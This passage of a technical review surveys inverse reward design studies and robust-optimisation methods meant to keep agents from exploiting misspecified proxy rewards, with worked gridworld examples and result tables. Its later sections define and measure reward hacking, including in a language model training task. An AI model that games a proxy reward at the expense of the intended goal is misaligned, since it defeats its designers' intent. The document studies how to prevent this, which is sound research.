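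IRD lowered the regret of the single reward, but Ratner and colleagues report neither the size of this improvement nor a significance test for it. Writing separate rewards led to significantly lower regret than writing a single reward, whether the robot took the single reward literally or reinterpreted it with IRD. The test statistic was larger against the reinterpreted reward (15.33) than against the literal one (10.32), although reinterpretation had narrowed the gap in regret. One explanation is that IRD made the results vary less from person to person, which would make a smaller gap easier to detect.

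The posterior mean helped, even though it ignores the agent's uncertainty, because a slider leaves people with many settings that work equally well on the training maps, and the one they stop at is partly arbitrary. Suppose Alice can choose any grass weight from −9 to 9, her true weight is −3, and every setting below −2 sends Rob along the long route. She pushes the slider to −9. With β = 0.5 and a uniform prior over the same range, the posterior mean is about −5.5 wherever she stops below −2. On a new map where crossing one cell of grass saves seven cells of dirt, the literal Rob goes round and, under Alice's true weight, scores 4 points less than the IRD agent, which crosses.

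Using the mean can also make things worse. If Alice had stopped at −2.5, and crossing one cell of grass saved only four cells of dirt, the literal Rob would be right to cross and the IRD agent would lose a point by going round. IRD should still do better on average if the prior and the observation model are about right, and the 100 maps tested whether it does.

Ratner and colleagues modelled the single reward as if the designer had chosen the same proxy in every environment:

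P(w̃ | w*, M̃₁, …, M̃ₙ) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ | w*, M̃ₙ)

This formula does not specify how to normalise the product. Suppose Alice writes one grass weight, −4 rather than −1, for two copies of her two-route map. If the agent multiplies two likelihoods that each have their own Z, it counts her decision twice and gives a true weight of −4 a probability of 0.915. If it uses one Z for the single decision, the probability is slightly lower, at 0.892.

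The second study used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Sixty people set four weights, for distance from the person's head and torso, the vase and the table. Separate rewards again led to significantly lower regret than a single reward, with or without IRD. Ratner and colleagues don't say whether IRD improved the single reward in this task, so their evidence that it helps with one human-written reward comes only from the gridworld.

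Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took people 51 percent less time on average and produced 70 percent less regret than writing the usual single reward. In the gridworld study, everyone wrote the separate rewards first, so they had more practice when they wrote the single one. That practice probably reduced the measured advantage of separate rewards.

A follow-up study with 80 people supports part of the reasoning behind IRD. Ratner and colleagues varied how many rewards would produce the target route on each map. Maps where few rewards worked were harder to design for but led to lower regret on new maps, because a reward that worked on them was more likely to be close to the true one. IRD relies on the same relationship, since its agent learns more from a proxy reward when the alternatives would have produced bad behavior.

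Showing people the target route limits what these studies can establish. The researchers did this so that everyone would have the same goal, but it also prompted participants to judge a reward by the behaviour it produced, which is how designers behave under Assumption 1. Booth and colleagues found that experts left to themselves often judge states one at a time. The participants also worked with a fixed set of features, so the studies didn't test what happens when a designer forgets one.

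### Simulated designers who answer questions

Mindermann and colleagues used full IRD, in which the designer can choose any proxy, as a baseline. Their own agent asks the designer a series of questions, each offering a limited choice of proxies, and uses IRD's inference to learn from every answer.

Asking a designer to choose between a few proxies can reveal preferences that an unrestricted choice can't. Suppose a map has three routes, which Alice might rank in any of six orders. If she is a perfect designer and can choose any proxy, she picks one that leads the agent to her favourite route. The other two routes could still be in either order, and asking her again would get the same answer. If the agent instead offers her two proxies, one leading to each of the other routes, her choice reveals which of them she prefers. The agent will need to know this on a test map where her favourite route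 is blocked.

The researchers tested this in two settings. In the flight-shopping task, the agent picks one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In Chilly World, it moves around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some hot and some cold, and should end up near the hot objects and away from the cold ones. The agent learned in one training environment and was then tested in 100 new ones.

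On the first question, a larger choice of proxies led to lower test regret, and full IRD did best. The order reversed after as few as five questions. By then the agent had mostly found the best behaviour in training, and it needed comparisons between worse behaviours to improve further. Full IRD also got 20 turns, although a designer would normally write only one final reward. The extra turns helped it less because the simulated designer kept choosing proxies that led to much the same behaviour.

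Choosing questions by how much they would reveal worked much better than either choosing them at random or using full IRD. Mindermann and colleagues report that IRD "remains too uncertain to generalize well". However, the first result, where the unrestricted choice did better, is the relevant one for someone who will write one reward and answer no questions.

These comparisons don't include a literal agent, so they don't measure how much IRD improves on taking the proxy at face value. The simulated designers also followed the agent's observation model exactly and chose as reliably from 10,000 proxies as from two. The researchers suspect real people would choose more accurately from a short list, which would make full IRD look worse.

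In the experiment with linear proxies, the true reward was quadratic and had hundreds of terms for pairs of features. An agent that allowed for these terms did best when it asked the designer to set one weight at a time and chose the other weights to make her answer informative. The agent that assumed a linear reward was confident but had high regret on the test environments.

A small example shows how this false confidence can arise. Suppose Alice doesn't mind dry grass or wet dirt, but wet grass is 4 points worse to her than dry dirt. Her training maps contain dry dirt, dry grass and wet grass, but no wet dirt. If the agent assumes a linear reward over grass and wetness, the only weights that fit are 0 for grass and −4 for wetness. It becomes certain that a puddle on a dirt path lowers the reward by 4 points, so it takes long detours around puddles Alice doesn't mind. An agent that also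 considers a weight on grass multiplied by wetness learns only that this weight and the wetness weight add up to −4, so it stays unsure about the puddle. Further questions about the same maps would make the linear agent more confident in its mistake.

### A car that learns from revised rewards

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, the robot chooses the next environment for the designer to consider. To test this, He and Dragan used a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost of three lanes while avoiding two other vehicles and two traffic cones. Its reward had six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from the other vehicles.

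The researchers first simulated a designer with a known true reward. She either revised a single reward to suit every environment so far or wrote a new reward for each new environment. After each round, the researchers compared the posterior mean with the designer's raw proxy in deployment environments where the other vehicles tended to start closer to the car. When the agent chose the design environments for their expected information, the posterior mean had significantly lower regret than the raw proxy in both versions. It also beat posteriors learned from random environments or from those that looked most crowded.

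In this test, the agent assumed a β of 1, but He and Dragan simulated the designer with a β of 0.1 divided by the number of environments. With five environments, the agent's β was therefore 50 times too high. They used the lower β to add noise, because a proxy that had to suit several environments otherwise approached the true reward too quickly. The inference therefore tolerated at least one large error about the designer's reliability, though it still assumed the correct form for her mistakes.

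The comparison gave IRD more information than the literal agent had. By the end, IRD's posterior combined evidence from up to ten proxies, while the literal agent used only the latest. Some of IRD's gain probably came from averaging out the designer's errors, and the result doesn't show how well IRD would have done with only one proxy.

Combining revisions of a single reward can also make the agent overconfident, because it treats each revision as an independent choice. Suppose Alice writes −4 for grass on her two-route map and then revises her reward twice for new maps that have no grass. She has no reason to change the grass weight, so she leaves it at −4. The agent then counts her original decision three times, and with β = 0.5, the probability it assigns to a true weight of −4 rises from 0.766 to 0.972.

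Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards for the same car. There was no true reward to compare with, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The car committed the fewest violations when the agent had chosen environments it expected to be informative. This shows that the agent chose useful environments, but the study compared only ways of choosing them and had no condition in which the car optimized the expert's reward as written.

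### Research since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run IRD itself. The latest study to build on its inference seems to be *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which uses a 12 × 12 gridworld. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) also uses the abbreviation "IRD", but for methods that search for a reward that trains a robot well, which is the forward problem. It compares these methods on 21 simulated tasks.

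*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has the nearest recent equivalent of the lava problem. An agent sees one demonstration in a small gridworld and must decide whether to cut through a cell whose reward is unknown. Under the posterior mean, cutting through is worth 8.0 and going round 5.2, so the agent cuts through. When each cell is valued at two standard deviations below its mean, cutting through is worth 2.7 and the agent goes round. The inference is Bayesian, as in IRD, but the evidence is a demonstration rather than a reward function written by a designer.

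### Robust optimisation with correlated proxies

Other recent methods are meant to protect an agent from a bad proxy without modelling how the designer chose it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) start from a reference policy, an existing and acceptable way of behaving. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the states and actions this policy visits, and they say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy earns. Their remedy, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy minus a penalty for visiting different states and actions from the reference policy.

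Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace this penalty with a worst case. Their agent considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. This problem has an exact solution for the inner step. After rescaling both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the agent's improvement on that policy in true reward is at least

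r × J̃ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − J̃²)

J̃ is the average proxy reward of the new policy, and χ² measures how much its visits differ from those of the reference policy. The agent maximises this lower bound.

Suppose Rob's reference policy picks one of three routes at random, and their rescaled proxy rewards are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. (For simplicity, each route counts as a single choice.) If Rob always takes the first route, J̃ is 1.22 and χ² is 2. With r = 0.9, the bound is 0.79, so he is sure to do better than choosing at random. With r = 0.4, it is −0.16, so he might do worse. The bound is zero at r = 0.5, where the true rewards could be 0, 1.22 and −1.22. The second route would then be the best, and the first would be no better than choosing at random.

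Both this method and IRD treat the proxy as partial evidence, but correlation depends on the numbers a reward assigns, while IRD's likelihood depends on the behaviour it produces. Suppose Alice's true weights for target, dirt and grass are (10, −1, −3), and the reference policy takes each of the two routes on her training map half the time. If she writes −300 for grass, Rob's best route is the same as with −3, so an IRD agent that expects perfect planning treats the two proxies alike. But the correlation between proxy and true reward, taken over the cells the reference policy visits, falls from 1 to 0.40, which makes −300 a poor proxy by this measure.

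The treatment of lava is more similar. If the reference policy never enters lava, the correlation places no limit on lava's reward, just as a lava-free training map leaves an IRD agent with its prior. The worst case for lava is unboundedly bad, so Rob avoids it without anyone having to specify a prior. For the same reason, he would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

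| What the agent needs | IRD | Robust optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the proxy is informative | The designer's training environment | The states the reference policy visits |
| How far to trust the proxy | Designer rationality, β | Correlation, r |
| What else she could have written | A set of proxies | Nothing |
| Where the evidence runs out | A prior over rewards | The worst case |

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in five simulated tasks. The table gives rewards relative to the reference policy, which scores 0. The worst-case columns use the least favourable reward at the r chosen for training and leave out states the reference policy never visited.

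| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, robust | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model training | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The worst-case score improved in every task, often by a large amount, but the method optimises that score. True reward rose in two tasks and fell in three. This comparison somewhat favoured ORPO, because the researchers chose its settings using the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. They chose r for their own method using the worst-case score.

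The pandemic task is the closest to Alice's problem, since its proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, which has a large weight in the true reward. ORPO did worse than the reference policy, and the robust agent did slightly better. A version that assumes a linear reward over known features did best, at 3.65, even though it trained without political cost as a feature. But all five tasks train and test the agent in the same kind of world, whereas IRD is meant for a robot that meets something new after its designer has finished. Liu and colleagues cite IRD but don't run it, so the two methods have no results on a common task.

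The robust agent's worst-case scores are all below zero. Copying the reference policy would have scored zero, so the guarantee didn't ensure an improvement in any task, although the true reward improved in all of them.

The choice of r also matters a great deal. In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues report results for values from 0.1 upwards in steps of 0.1. Of the eight values up to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a policy that earned more true reward than the reference policy. Using this method instead of modelling the designer therefore still requires deciding how far to trust her proxy, by setting r rather than IRD's β. Either parameter usually has to be set without seeing the true reward, which would show whether the value was right.
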